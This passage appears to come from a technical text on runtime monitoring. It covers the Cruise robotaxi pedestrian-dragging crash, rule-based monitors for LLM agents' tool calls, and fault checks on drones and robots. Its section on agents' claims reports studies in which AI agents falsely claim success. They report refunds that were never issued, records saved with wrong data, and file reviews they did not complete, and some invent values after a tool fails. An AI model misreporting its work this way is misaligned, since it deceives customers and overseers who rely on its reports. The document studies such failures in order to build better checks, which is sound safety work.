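The taxi had no one on board. It was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver, and both cars set off when the light turned green. A woman then began to cross on the far side of the intersection, against her signal. While she crossed the taxi's lane, the taxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She cleared the lane, but oncoming traffic made her stop in the next one, where the Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her in front of the taxi. The Nissan's driver fled.

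The taxi's software predicted the paths of both the woman and the Nissan. By 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit her, these paths were consistent with a collision between the two. However, the software only checked whether either path would conflict with the taxi's own, so it did not use the predictions to warn of that collision. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, recommends slowing down when other road users may collide, even if predicting where a person will land is impractical.

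The software lost its steady track of the woman after the Nissan hit her. It braked because a simpler check detected something in the space ahead. This check did not have to identify the object, because the software treated anything unidentified as a possible person. The check predicted a collision 0.41 seconds before impact, and the software sent the first braking command 0.16 seconds later. By then, braking could only slow the taxi from 19.1 to 18.6 mph before it hit her.

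Exponent calculates that the taxi could have narrowly avoided the pedestrian by braking 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead of it. It also concludes that contact may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. These findings are hard to reconcile, since the Nissan hit her about two seconds before the taxi's last chance to brake in time.

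Exponent adds that a human driver would probably have hit her too, because people typically take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. But the software's predictions had indicated a collision almost five seconds ahead. Koopman also notes that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and that slowing down would have given the taxi more time.

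### Two wrong answers that set the taxi moving again

After the impact, the taxi braked to a stop in 1.78 seconds. The table lists the decisions that started and ended its second movement, with Exponent's timings.

| Seconds after impact | Test | Result | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Was the impact at the front or the side? | Side, wrongly | Choose to pull over |
| By 1.83 | Is the taxi already in the outermost lane? | No, wrongly | Start driving |
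| 3.8 | Is a wheel slipping? | Yes, correctly | Traction control reacts, but the taxi drives on |
| 5.8 | Do the wheels' rotations match? | No, correctly | Slow to a stop |

To choose a response to a collision, the software had to estimate what the taxi had hit and where on the car the impact was. As a cautious default, it treated every object other than a motor vehicle or another large object as a person. Exponent therefore concludes that the failure to keep identifying the woman as a pedestrian did not affect what happened after the impact.

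The estimate of the impact's location had no such protection. The software derived it from the tracks of nearby objects just before contact. At that distance, the taxi's laser scanners could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the taxi and recorded a side impact, which it rated as less severe than a frontal one. It responded to side impacts by stopping the taxi in the outermost lane, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, after which the taxi would have stayed where it was.

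The software had just braked for something in front of the taxi, which was also evidence against a side impact. As with the two lost landers, the disagreement alone could not show which source was wrong. But unlike a lander, a stopped taxi can wait, so the software could have assumed the more dangerous case and kept the taxi still.

Even after the wrong classification, the taxi did not need to move. It was already in the outermost lane, with only a bicycle lane between it and the kerb. But the software's map labelled the edge of the lane incorrectly, so the software treated the position as unacceptable and drove on 0.05 seconds after stopping. Cruise said in January 2024 that the map error contributed to the movement but was not a leading cause. A correct classification or a correct judgement of the position would probably have kept the taxi still. Koopman argues that map errors are inevitable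 and that such a system must be safe despite them.

Neither test could have reliably protected the woman, because neither checked whether the space under and around the taxi was clear. After an actual side impact in an inner lane, both tests would have given correct results, but the taxi could still have driven off with someone underneath.

### A useful stop from a wrong diagnosis

The taxi reached 7.7 mph while dragging the woman. A consistency check on the rotation of its four wheels stopped it. The wheels turn at nearly the same rate when a car drives straight, but her body was obstructing the taxi, and the left rear wheel's rotation increasingly differed from that of the others.

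According to Exponent, the check responded to an accumulated difference. If such a check allows a difference of 2 m in the distance the wheels have rolled, a wheel whose speed differs by 1 m/s reaches the limit after two seconds, while a 0.2-second slip at the same rate adds only 0.2 m. Like a persistence count, this method delays detection, and the taxi responded four seconds after it had started moving again.

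The Quinn Emanuel report, as quoted by The Autopian (2024), states that the software diagnosed a failed wheel-speed sensor. The sensor was working, and the wheel was turning on the woman's leg. Without the false diagnosis, the taxi could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m) to find a place to stop.

The stop depended on how Cruise had ranked the fault. The company used five levels for faults, each with its own response.

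| Level | Response |
|---|---|
| 1 | Continue normal service for the day |
| 2 | Finish the current trip, under stricter limits if necessary |
| 3 | Pull over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Slow gradually to a stop, away from places such as intersections |
| 5 | Stop quickly in the current lane |

Exponent calls the taxi's response an immediate stop, but Koopman matches it to the gradual stop at level 4. The timing supports Koopman. The taxi took three seconds to stop from at most 7.7 mph, an average deceleration of no more than about 1.2 m/s². Its average deceleration after the impact had been about four times that. If Cruise had ranked the fault at level 3, the taxi would have had to pull over, which it was already trying to do.

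A wrong diagnosis can produce the right response when different causes call for the same action. Stopping is sensible whether a sensor has failed or something is caught under a wheel. But designers who don't know that a check protects against both problems could easily remove it. For example, they might reduce false alarms by ignoring wheel mismatches after a traction-control event, since a slipping wheel can cause a mismatch even when the sensor works. With that change, the Cruise taxi would have diagnosed the mismatch more accurately but kept going.

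The diagnosis also affects what people do next, because they would send a technician if told of a failed sensor but call an ambulance if told that a person was under the car.

### What a check before moving would have needed to observe

Koopman concludes that after a collision, a car should not move until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who may be under the car. Neither Cruise nor Exponent published a design for such a check, so the one below is inferred from what the taxi and its remote operators could observe.

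| Evidence | When it was available | What it suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Track of the woman | Until 0.3 seconds before impact | A person had been close to the taxi and had not been seen to leave |
| Anti-lock braking event | 0.23 seconds after impact | A front wheel might have run over something |
| Left side camera | From impact until the final stop | Feet and lower legs were visible beside the taxi |
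| Remote operators' video and sound | Within about 5 seconds of impact | A person had landed on the front of the taxi, and there were bumps |

The camera images were the most direct evidence. The software briefly detected the woman's legs but did not classify or track them. Koopman suggests that the software had not been trained on such images. A better detector would help, but a check that relied on it alone would still let the car move whenever the detector missed someone.

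A safer rule would require positive evidence that the person is clear. In the past-time notation used earlier, it could be

□(move → ¬(¬clear S impact)).

Here, "clear" means that the software or a remote operator has located everyone involved at a safe distance from the car. The car may not move unless this has happened since the last impact. An unidentified object would count as a person, as it already did in Cruise's software. The woman's disappearance from the tracking data would then have blocked the movement instead of allowing it. Each sighting would also need to expire after a set time, like the rover's observation of an empty cell.

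Cruise's remote operators, contractors in Arizona, could have given this confirmation. The taxi contacted them but did not wait for an answer, and it was already pulling over when they connected. Waiting would have delayed the decision by at least a few seconds. The operators might also have needed more camera views, since video of the impact alone could not show whether the woman was still underneath.

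Zoox later reported a similar problem. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes an electric scooter rider who hit a stopped robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. At speeds below 0.5 m/s, Zoox's software could fail to detect a person lying in certain places next to the vehicle. A separate system detected impacts and alerted remote staff, but an alert protects a fallen person only if the car waits for the reply. Zoox updated the software on all 270 affected vehicles.

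### Checking the manoeuvre and its result

If the check before moving had not stopped the car, a post-condition check could still have shortened the dragging. As with the rover that slipped on sand, a monitor could have compared the wheels' speed with the car's speed as measured by cameras or laser scanners, and required the two to match within a second of the command to drive.

The traction-control event suggests that this condition was false two seconds after the taxi started moving. If the taxi had braked then, its final braking would have started two seconds earlier. Wheels also slip on ice or wet leaves, so the same limit would cause many unnecessary stops in normal driving. However, a designer could use a much stricter limit immediately after the taxi may have hit a person, because a false alarm would only keep the taxi where it was for longer.

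The check at the end of the manoeuvre would need to confirm that the taxi had stopped in the outermost lane and that nobody was under or next to it. The first condition alone would have been met with the woman still underneath. If the check failed, the car should stay still and alert people. Repeating the manoeuvre, as the robot arm tried again after failing to grasp a cloth, could make the injuries worse.

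Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. A bystander called about two minutes after the crash, and the responders had to ask the remote operators to keep the taxi still.

### Pulling over as a "minimal risk condition"

Cruise designed the pull-over to reach a minimal risk condition, the industry's term for the stopped state an automated car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. According to Koopman, the definition in SAE J3016, the standard for automated driving terms, requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. It does not require the lowest possible risk or cover the danger to someone already under the car.

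Cruise had reasons to avoid blocking traffic. San Francisco's emergency responders had complained dozens of times about robotaxis that blocked roads or disrupted emergency scenes. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out that a car that stops in place for safety can increase the risk to other people by delaying emergency responders. Koopman thinks this criticism may have led Cruise to program its cars to pull over immediately, although the investigation does not confirm it.

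Stopping in the lane is also a poor universal response. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* describes robotaxis that appeared to stop in intersections and active lanes during a power cut in San Francisco. Smith wants the SAE definition of a minimal risk condition to set a minimum standard, so that not every stopped position would qualify. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) also questions safety frameworks that rely on slowing or stopping whenever the software is uncertain.

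After hitting a person, the car can stay still until the person is clear and then leave the lane. A Waymo robotaxi did this after hitting a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, according to the company's statement in Fox News' *Driverless Waymo vehicle strikes child in California* (2026). The car stayed stopped while the child stood up and walked to the pavement, then moved to the side of the road. This case was easier because the child was visibly moving away. If someone is trapped, the car has to keep blocking the lane until rescuers arrive.

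Koopman thinks that while the technology is immature, it is unwise to let a car move after an injury without input from a human driver or a very fast response from a remote operator. Waiting for a human would sometimes block a lane after a harmless bump, but the delay could be short if an operator connected within seconds, as happened here, and had enough camera views to confirm that the area was clear.

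### The recall and the end of the service

The day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until its cars could better detect people near or under them. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided against it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case".

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) later estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The recall covered 950 copies of the driving software. At the estimated rate, 950 taxis each driving 100 miles a day could have such a collision as often as every 15 weeks or as rarely as every three years, even though it would be rare for any one car.

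According to the filing, the defect was in the collision detection software, which could wrongly make the taxi pull over after hitting a pedestrian lying low in its path. Cruise said that with the update, the taxi would have stayed where it was in the October crash. The filing does not describe a separate check that the space under the car is clear. Without one, the decision to move could still depend on the software classifying the collision correctly.

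On 24 October, before the recall, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) stopped Cruise's commercial driverless service in the state with its *Order of Suspension* (2023). The DMV judged the vehicles unsafe and accused Cruise of failing to disclose the pull-over when they met the day after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had tried to show the full video, but that connection problems had probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly, and that nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging.

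The first videos that the taxi sent automatically had also left out the dragging. One of Cruise's directors discovered the dragging from the remote operators' data more than six hours after the crash. An automatic report that the taxi had moved again after hitting a possible person could have alerted the company much sooner.

Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October. Vogt resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. It later left the robotaxi business, as NBC Miami reports.

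## Software agents: rules on tool calls and checks of the resulting state

The language model in a software agent acts by calling tools, such as programs that search a database, edit a file or send a payment. Each call consists of a tool's name and its arguments, for example an order number and an amount. A monitor can read the exact call before it runs, and can often read the result from a database afterwards. For example, it can look up whether a payment appears in a shop's ledger, whereas the Cruise taxi's software had to estimate what it had hit.

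### Three checks on one refund

Suppose a customer returns shoes that cost $80, and a shop's agent issues the refund. All three kinds of check apply:

- Variable check: the amount is above zero and at most $80.
- Requirement monitor: no refund comes before identity verification, or □(refund → P verified) in past-time notation.
- Post-condition check: the ledger afterwards shows exactly one refund for this order, of the amount in the agent's call.

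If the monitors only log violations and block nothing, each error below triggers just one of them.

| Error | Amount limit | Identity rule | Ledger check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent enters $800 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| The agent skips the verification | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| The payment tool reports success but records nothing | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| The tool's reply gets lost, so the agent repeats the call | Passes | Passes | Fails |

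The ledger check passes in the first row because the ledger matches the call, and the call itself was wrong.

The double payment in the last row is an easy mistake, because a timeout looks the same whether the refund failed or only the reply was lost. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a check after each call that returns true, false or unknown. Unknown is for databases that take time to update. If a refund can take 30 seconds to appear in the ledger, its absence after five seconds doesn't show that it failed, and an agent that assumed it had and retried would pay twice. The check only reads data, so the monitor can safely repeat it until the 30 seconds are over.

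The check also has to identify the right refund. A customer who returned two $80 pairs from one order should get two refunds, so it is safer to give each request a unique number and look for exactly one entry with that number.

### How an AgentSpec rule works

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing such rules. Each rule names a trigger, one or more conditions and an enforcement. The identity rule for refunds could look like this:

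```
rule @verify_before_refund
trigger Refund
check
    !identity_verified
enforce
    stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The conditions describe the forbidden situation, as in Herschel's monitoring table, and AgentSpec applies the enforcement only if all of them are true. Each condition is a Python function that receives the user's request and the record of the agent's steps so far. AgentSpec has no operator for time or order, so `identity_verified` has to search the record itself. A mistake in that code would make the rule wrong.

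A rule's trigger can be a particular action, a change in the environment or the end of the task. The rule can be enforced in four ways: stopping the agent, asking the user for permission, running a predefined action, or telling the model which rule it has violated and letting it plan again.

Wang and colleagues built AgentSpec into LangChain, a common framework for agents. In LangChain, the model repeatedly plans an action, runs it and reads the result. AgentSpec can intervene before an action runs, after its result arrives and when the agent finishes. The amount limit and the identity rule should be checked before the action runs, and the ledger should be checked afterwards, or when the agent finishes if the ledger updates slowly.

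### AgentSpec's results on code, household robots and driving

The team gave the coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online. The agent refused some and tried to run a program for 422. Handwritten rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The rules flagged none of the 58 programs in two categories, and inspection showed that these programs did not contain the flaw the instruction had asked for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91%, which fits the paper's claim of over 90%. The researchers, acting as the user, judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless and let them run, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

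The household robot received dangerous tasks in ten categories, such as pouring water onto a laptop. It completed up to 79% of the tasks in a category without rules and none with them. One rule, which lets the robot pour only onto objects on a list of things that may get wet, covered 96 of the 250 dangerous cases. With the rules, the share of safe tasks it completed fell slightly, from 59% to 54%.

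In the driving tests, the rules prevented violations in all eight scenarios, including running a red light and speeding in fog. The team adapted these rules from earlier work on the same scenarios, so the result shows that AgentSpec can express and enforce them, but not how well they would work in new situations.

Evaluating the conditions took about 3 milliseconds for the coding agent, whose tasks lasted 25 seconds on average, and about 1 millisecond for the robot, whose tasks averaged 10 seconds. Asking the user or the model takes far longer, so false alarms add more delay than the checks.

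### Rules written by a language model

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, write the rules. For the coding agent and the robot, they gave o1 a tenth of the risky cases as examples and tested its rules on the rest. The rules caught 87% of the risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios.

The robot result is harder to interpret because the paper gives two figures for the share of risky cases the rules stopped. One is 95.56%, which it also reports as the rules' precision. The other is the recall, 70.96%. If the recall figure is right, the rules missed about 29% of the dangerous tasks.

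Some rules were too narrow. One covered only the sensitive files named in the examples, and another applied the speed limit for fog only in the fast lane. Others were too broad, such as one that banned all pouring, including watering a plant. Current models are much stronger than o1 and may avoid these mistakes, but a vague guideline would still leave its author's meaning unclear.

### Rules about order and stored data

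Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C, whose language includes "before" and "after" and can look up stored data. Their identity rule is stricter than the one above because it requires the agent, before opening an order, to have successfully looked up the customer who owns it. With "P verified" alone, the agent could verify one customer and then issue a refund to another. Another of their rules allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card.

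When the model proposes a call that would break a rule, Agent-C makes it write a different one before anything runs. On retail customer-service tasks with the open model Qwen3-32B, the agent obeyed the shop's rules in every run, compared with 84% of runs under AgentSpec. It completed 53% of tasks without breaking a rule, compared with 37% under AgentSpec and 26% with no monitor. Agent-C's design blocks every call that would violate its formal rules, so the perfect score doesn't show that those rules captured everything in the shop's written policy.

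An Agent-C rule cannot refer to the result of the call it is checking, so it cannot express the ledger check. Other systems combine checks before and after a call. *ToolGate* (2026) gives every tool a contract with a precondition and a post-condition. For a tool that lists files, the current folder must exist, and the returned list must match the folder's contents. *StateMirror* (2026) focuses on preconditions and compares a coding agent's proposed call with the actual files and installed packages.

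*Soteria* (2026) runs each call only after it passes the rules, then tests the result. If the agent cancels a reservation and the returned record doesn't show it as cancelled, the system halts. But if a call fails with a network timeout, the model may try again. Retrying a refund could cause the double payment described above unless the ledger is checked first.

### How often agents' claims differ from the actual state

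Without a check of the resulting state, a company has only the agent's report that a refund went through. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that told a customer it had processed a $686 refund when the database contained no record of one. Advani analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight families of models. The final database was wrong in 1,730 runs, and the agent claimed success in 616 of those, which is 36% of the failures and 6% of all runs.

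The share was 45–48% of failures for airline and retail tasks but 3% for telecom, where the simulated customer could also check the state. This suggests that independent checking helps, but with only one such domain, other explanations remain possible.

Advani also tested whether language models could find the false claims by reading transcripts. If a person could review 10% of the runs, those selected by the best model would include 13% of the false claims, while those selected by a simple classifier based on word frequencies would include 72%. The models tended to accept confident closing sentences as evidence of success. For a refund, a database query would show whether it had been made.

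Agents can also enter wrong data and still report success. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) had six agents operate older Windows programs by mouse and keyboard, then compared the databases and files with the intended result. One agent reported that it had added a new patient, but it had saved the insurance number as 4212505 instead of 1234567890. With instructions written by experts, each agent falsely reported success in 0 to 29% of its 28 runs. Kimi K2.5 did so most often, in 8 of the 20 runs it reported as successful. GPT-5.4 never did, but it completed only one task.

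Some tasks, such as reviewing files, may leave no result in a database, but the record of tool calls can show which files an agent opened. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used this record to check 12 recent models that were asked to review sets of files. The test was lenient, since reading a single distinctive line counted as opening a file. Agents still skipped at least one file in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the final report was misleading because it claimed a complete review or did not mention the skipped files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

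*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that in 10–25% of cases where a tool fails, agents state a value the tool never returned or invent a reason for withholding one. This happens mostly when the tool's response does not signal the failure. Adding one sentence to the agent's instructions that named a failure state to report reduced the rate by about a factor of ten.

### A correct result reached by breaking the rules

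A state check can miss rules the agent broke on the way to a correct result. If the agent refunds $80 without verifying the customer, the ledger still shows the correct refund. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined runs that a customer-service benchmark had scored as successes. Depending on the model, 27–78% of these runs contained at least one violation, such as a forbidden action, an invented policy or a disregarded customer preference. A language model identified the violations, and the researchers confirmed about 94% of those they reviewed by hand.

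Some of these violations were in what the agent told the customer, so rules on tool calls would not have caught them. A requirement monitor can, however, block the forbidden actions.

### Scoring after a test and checking during operation

Most of these comparisons of claims and results come from scoring after a test, when the designers already know the correct final state, but their methods are still useful for designing monitors. *ComponentBench* (2026) counts a change on a website only once the agent has committed it, for example by pressing "Save". *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) also checks the state before the run, so that an agent cannot pass by doing nothing if the goal is already met.

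When an agent is in use, its monitor has no predefined correct result to check against. For a refund, the monitor can take the expected ledger entry from the tool call, but for a request such as "prepare my tax records", it has to work out what the result should be.

Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *StateAct*, tested a check of this kind on 108 long computer tasks. When the agent declares that it has finished, a separate language model checks the result using the user's instruction and the saved files, but not the agent's account of its work. If the check finds a problem, the agent gets up to three chances to correct it. In one case, only 8 of 14 events were in the calendar, although a downloaded copy was complete. The agent fully completed 27% of the tasks with this check and 23% without it.

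Eight of the check's nine final rejections were correct, but it passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. It was good at detecting missing or unsaved files but poor at detecting wrong values. To test a value, the check had to work it out again from the same sources, and it often made the same mistake as the agent.

*StructAgent* (2026) uses fixed tests instead, such as checking whether a file exists or a program is running. If it cannot confirm an outcome, it leaves the task open and reports this to the planner. Such tests are more predictable, but someone has to choose suitable ones for each task.

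### What is easier and harder than with robots

*From Language to Action* (2026) reports that language models that control robots also overestimate their own success. A software agent's results are usually easier to check. A ledger query has no sensor noise, so the monitor doesn't need a persistence count. Results are harder to check from the screen because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a spreadsheet cell can show the same total whether it contains a formula or a typed number.

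Some actions are also reversible. A program can restore a deleted file from a copy, whereas the Cruise taxi could not undo its movement. Blocking an error is still better than repairing it. Reintjes and colleagues note that a failed run that changes nothing only has to be repeated, while a wrong patient record needs correcting. Someone may use the wrong insurance number before the record is corrected, and restoring the whole database would erase other people's work.

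Stating what the agent should do is the harder part. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) gives "escalate appropriately" as an example of a goal that depends on context and is only partly specified. A shop could turn part of this goal into a rule, such as passing every refund above $500 to a person, but that rule would miss a distressed customer with a $20 complaint.

Messages are a particular problem because an agent cannot undo one after a customer has read it. A monitor could therefore treat sending "we have refunded you" as an action with its own precondition, and hold the message until the ledger check has passed. The monitor would have to recognise that claim in any wording, unless the shop required the agent to confirm refunds with a fixed template. While the ledger is still updating, the agent could truthfully write that it has requested the refund.

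## What each check catches, misses and costs

A shop's ledger gives a monitor exact data about a refund, but a drone's monitor has to rely on sensors, which may themselves be faulty. The type of fault determines which check reports it and how soon. The checks are easiest to compare on a single machine, so this comparison starts with one delivery drone and three faults.

### Three faults on one delivery drone

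Suppose the drone's altimeter reports ten times a second and its satellite positioning receiver once a second. The drone has five monitors:

- The altitude reading must lie between 0 and 120 m.
- The position must change by at most 25 m from one reading to the next.
- The drone must stay inside its permitted area.
- Near an airfield, it must fly no higher than 80 m.
- After a climb command, the altitude reading must rise within three seconds.

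The altimeter reading freezes at 50 m while the drone is flying level near the airfield. The range check passes, and so does the check on the 80 m limit, because it uses the same altimeter. Four minutes later the autopilot commands a climb to 70 m at 2 m/s. The post-condition check fails after three seconds, when the drone is actually at 56 m. Without this check, the autopilot would keep climbing because the reading never reaches 70 m. After 15 seconds the drone would break the 80 m limit, and no monitor would report it.

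If a drone's altimeter reading doesn't change after a command to climb, height data from the positioning receiver could show whether the altimeter or the motors had failed. Satellite heights are often wrong by several metres, though, so the monitor might have to wait for a larger rise. A variable check could find a frozen altimeter without waiting for a command. A working altimeter's readings normally vary by a few centimetres, so 20 identical readings in two seconds would be suspicious. But if the altimeter rounds to whole metres, it could also give identical readings when the drone is simply hovering.

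Now suppose the altimeter works but one reading from the positioning receiver puts the drone 300 m east of its true position. The rate-of-change check fails at once and again a second later, when the readings return to normal, so one bad reading produces two reports. If the false position is outside the permitted area, the area monitor also reports a violation, unless the variable check runs first and discards the reading.

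In the third case, both sensors work. The drone is hovering 60 m inside the boundary when a wind too strong for its motors pushes it outwards at 2 m/s. The altitude is normal, the position changes by only 2 m per reading and no climb command is pending, so only the area monitor can detect the fault. If it reacts when the drone is 20 m inside the boundary, 20 seconds have passed and ten remain before the drone crosses. Ordering the drone to brake would be useless because its motors can't hold it in place. It would have to land, or descend to where the wind is usually weaker.

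| Fault | Check that reports it | Detection time | Information needed | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen altimeter | Post-condition check | 3 seconds after the next climb command | Commands and altitude | A heavy parcel delays the climb |
| Frozen altimeter | Variable check for identical readings | 2 seconds | Recent altitude readings | The drone hovers and the altimeter rounds its readings |
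| Position spike | Variable check for rate of change | At the first bad reading | Two positions and a maximum speed | The first correct reading after a gap in reception |
| Wind drift | Requirement monitor | 20 seconds, 10 before the crossing | Position, a map of the area and a margin | A planned route passes close to the boundary |

No check detects all three faults. Of the five original monitors, only the post-condition check detects the frozen altimeter, and it detects nothing between commands.

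### What invalid inputs revealed about robot software

Testers often send software invalid values to see whether it crashes. In *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues (2021) at Carnegie Mellon University found that a robot can behave dangerously even when its software doesn't crash. They replayed recorded messages inside a robot's software and replaced individual values, such as a speed, with invalid ones. They looked for crashes and for violations of safety rules, which they call invariants.

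A written safety specification was available for only one of the nine mature commercial and defence systems tested, an unmanned ground vehicle. Of the 27 bugs found on that vehicle, 22 were detected only because a rule was broken. Half of those 22 broke rules involving time or the system's state, which a simple limit check could not express. For the other eight systems, the researchers derived rules from documentation or normal behaviour. The paper's table lists 16 rule violations among these systems' 48 bugs, though the text gives different counts for two of the systems. A written specification may have helped expose more of the vehicle's bugs, but the systems were too different for the comparison to prove it.

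Some of the broken rules were simple speed limits. If software rejects a commanded speed only when it is greater than 5 m/s, a command of −50 m/s passes, just as Schiaparelli's negative altitude passed a test with only an upper limit. NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer stores for an undefined result such as zero divided by zero, also passes, because every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. Accepting a speed only if it lies between −5 and 5 m/s is safer because it rejects both. Zizyte and colleagues found that negative or NaN speeds caused violations in several systems.

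The drone software ArduPilot let a drone exceed its speed limit even when the inputs were valid. The drone's speed in each of two directions was within the limit, but its combined speed was not. With a limit of 5 m/s, for example, a drone moving north at 4 m/s and east at 4 m/s has a speed of √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 m/s.

Where the documentation gave no limit on the time between messages, the researchers could also flag any gap more than three times as long as the longest normal one. Investigating such gaps on the ground vehicle led them to possible infinite loops. A test of a different robot showed that its arm could hit its own body. The developers received the report but did not fix the fault, and the collision later happened in use, damaging the arm's tool beyond repair.

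The researchers could evaluate these rules on logs after each test, so the bug counts do not show how many false alarms the same rules would raise in daily use, or whether the alarms would leave time to respond. *A Case Study on Runtime Monitoring of an Autonomous Research Vehicle*, by Kane, Chowdhury and colleagues, has the same limitation. Their monitor, EgMon, found violations of several safety requirements in logs from the vehicle's tests. EgMon checks rules with time limits "eagerly". If a rule forbids acceleration for five seconds after braking and the car accelerates after one second, EgMon reports the violation without waiting for the five seconds to end.

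### Limits inferred from successful runs

A robot's programs may exchange hundreds of values, and engineers usually write checks for only a few of them. Software can instead infer limits from recordings of successful runs. It starts with a template such as "x is at least c" and fills in c from the first reading. If a later reading breaks the limit, the software relaxes or discards the limit. For a drone with recorded landing speeds of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7 m/s, the inferred range is 0.4 to 0.7 m/s. A landing at 0.3 m/s would violate the lower limit, even though it is gentler than the recorded landings.

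In *Inferring and monitoring invariants in robotic systems*, Jiang, Elbaum and Detweiler (2016) used this method on a small drone that lands on a moving platform. From 83 successful landings, their program inferred 1,059 limits on 56 variables in just over six minutes. Some limits relate two variables. The program plots one against the other and draws a polygon around all the points, so the monitor can detect an unusual combination of two individually normal values. Other limits apply to how fast a value changes or how often messages arrive.

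Many limits apply in only one operating mode. The drone should be almost directly above the platform when landing, but need not be when searching for it. The program therefore divided the recordings by mode before inferring limits, much as Herschel's table had separate entries for when a unit was on and when it was off. Stein, Elbaum and colleagues (2020) argue in *Probabilistic Conditional System Invariant Generation with Bayesian Inference* that earlier methods could not capture the wide range of states that affect a mobile robot's behaviour, or handle the uncertainty in its variables.

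When the landing monitor detected a violation, it aborted the landing and the drone tried again. Jiang and colleagues ran 20 trials under normal conditions and five in each of six unexpected situations, both with and without the monitor.

| Situation | Success without monitor | Success with monitor | Example of a violated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 35% | 95% | Drone's position relative to the platform |
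| Strong wind | 0% | 100% | Acceleration for a given tilt |
| Object on the platform | 0% | 100% | Drone's height at the end of the landing |
| Platform that tips over | 20% | 80% | Platform's tilt |
| Slow position updates | 20% | 80% | Message rate |
| False positions that lure the drone away | 20% | 80% | Platform's apparent speed |
| No platform at the reported position | 0% | 100% | Drone's height |

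Success meant not landing when there was an object on the platform or no platform. The paper reports that the monitor reduced the overall failure rate from 76% to 11%. The results in the table imply failure rates of 80% and 8% over the 50 trials, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the improvement is large either way.

Under normal conditions, the monitor increased the average time for a successful landing from 36 to 63 seconds. On the platform that tipped over, the drone restarted its landing 16 times on average. Some violations would not have led to a crash, but a needless abort delays a drone by only a few seconds. The same number of false alarms would be unacceptable if each one restarted a spacecraft.

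The monitor added little delay, averaging 0.35 milliseconds per message, whereas ROSMonitoring added several milliseconds per action to a robot's commands. An earlier paper on the same experiment, Jiang, Elbaum and Detweiler's *Reducing Failure Rates of Robotic Systems though Inferred Invariants Monitoring*, gives the delay as 35 milliseconds. The lower figure is more plausible because the later paper compares it with the 0.5 milliseconds added by moving a program to another computer.

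The number of limits is a bigger concern. If each of 1,000 limits independently raised a false alarm on one flight in 10,000, about 10% of flights would have at least one. A limit can also raise a false alarm because the surroundings have changed. Jiang and colleagues inferred limits from 16 indoor flights of a drone that collects water samples, then checked them on a successful flight over a lake. The flight violated 24 of 300 limits, not counting the two-variable polygons, which had too little training data. One of the 24 required at least 20 position updates a second, which the indoor tracking system provided but satellite positioning did not.

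These violations were useful for testing, and the team changed its indoor tests to resemble outdoor flights more closely. A missing limit also led to the discovery of a fault in a pump's controller. The developer expected the program to find that the water sensor was always wet when the pump was on, but it had not, because the controller sometimes turned the pump on when it was out of the water. Hundreds of field tests had not exposed this fault, which probably contributed to the early failure of a pump.

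Inferred limits describe what happened in the recordings, whether or not it was safe. If every recorded flight passed too close to a building, the inferred limit would allow that distance. An engineer still has to decide which limits represent real requirements and which violations justify a response.

### Checking the present or predicting the future

A monitor that checks only the current state can warn too late, even if its requirement is correct. Suppose a car has fuel for 10 km, its route is 8 km long, and its planner proposes a detour that adds 3 km. A monitor that checks whether the tank is empty reports nothing until the car stops 1 km short of its destination. A predictive monitor compares the remaining fuel with the remaining distance and can reject the detour before the car takes it.

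In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) measured this difference in a driving simulator. They introduced faults that made the planner skip required checkpoints, enter restricted areas or use up its fuel budget. They tested each monitor on the same 108 runs. When a monitor rejected a command, the car switched to a fallback that slowed it down and kept it in its lane.

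| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Average fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Driving safety only, predicted | 48% | 0% | 2.8 |
| Driving safety and mission rules, predicted | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

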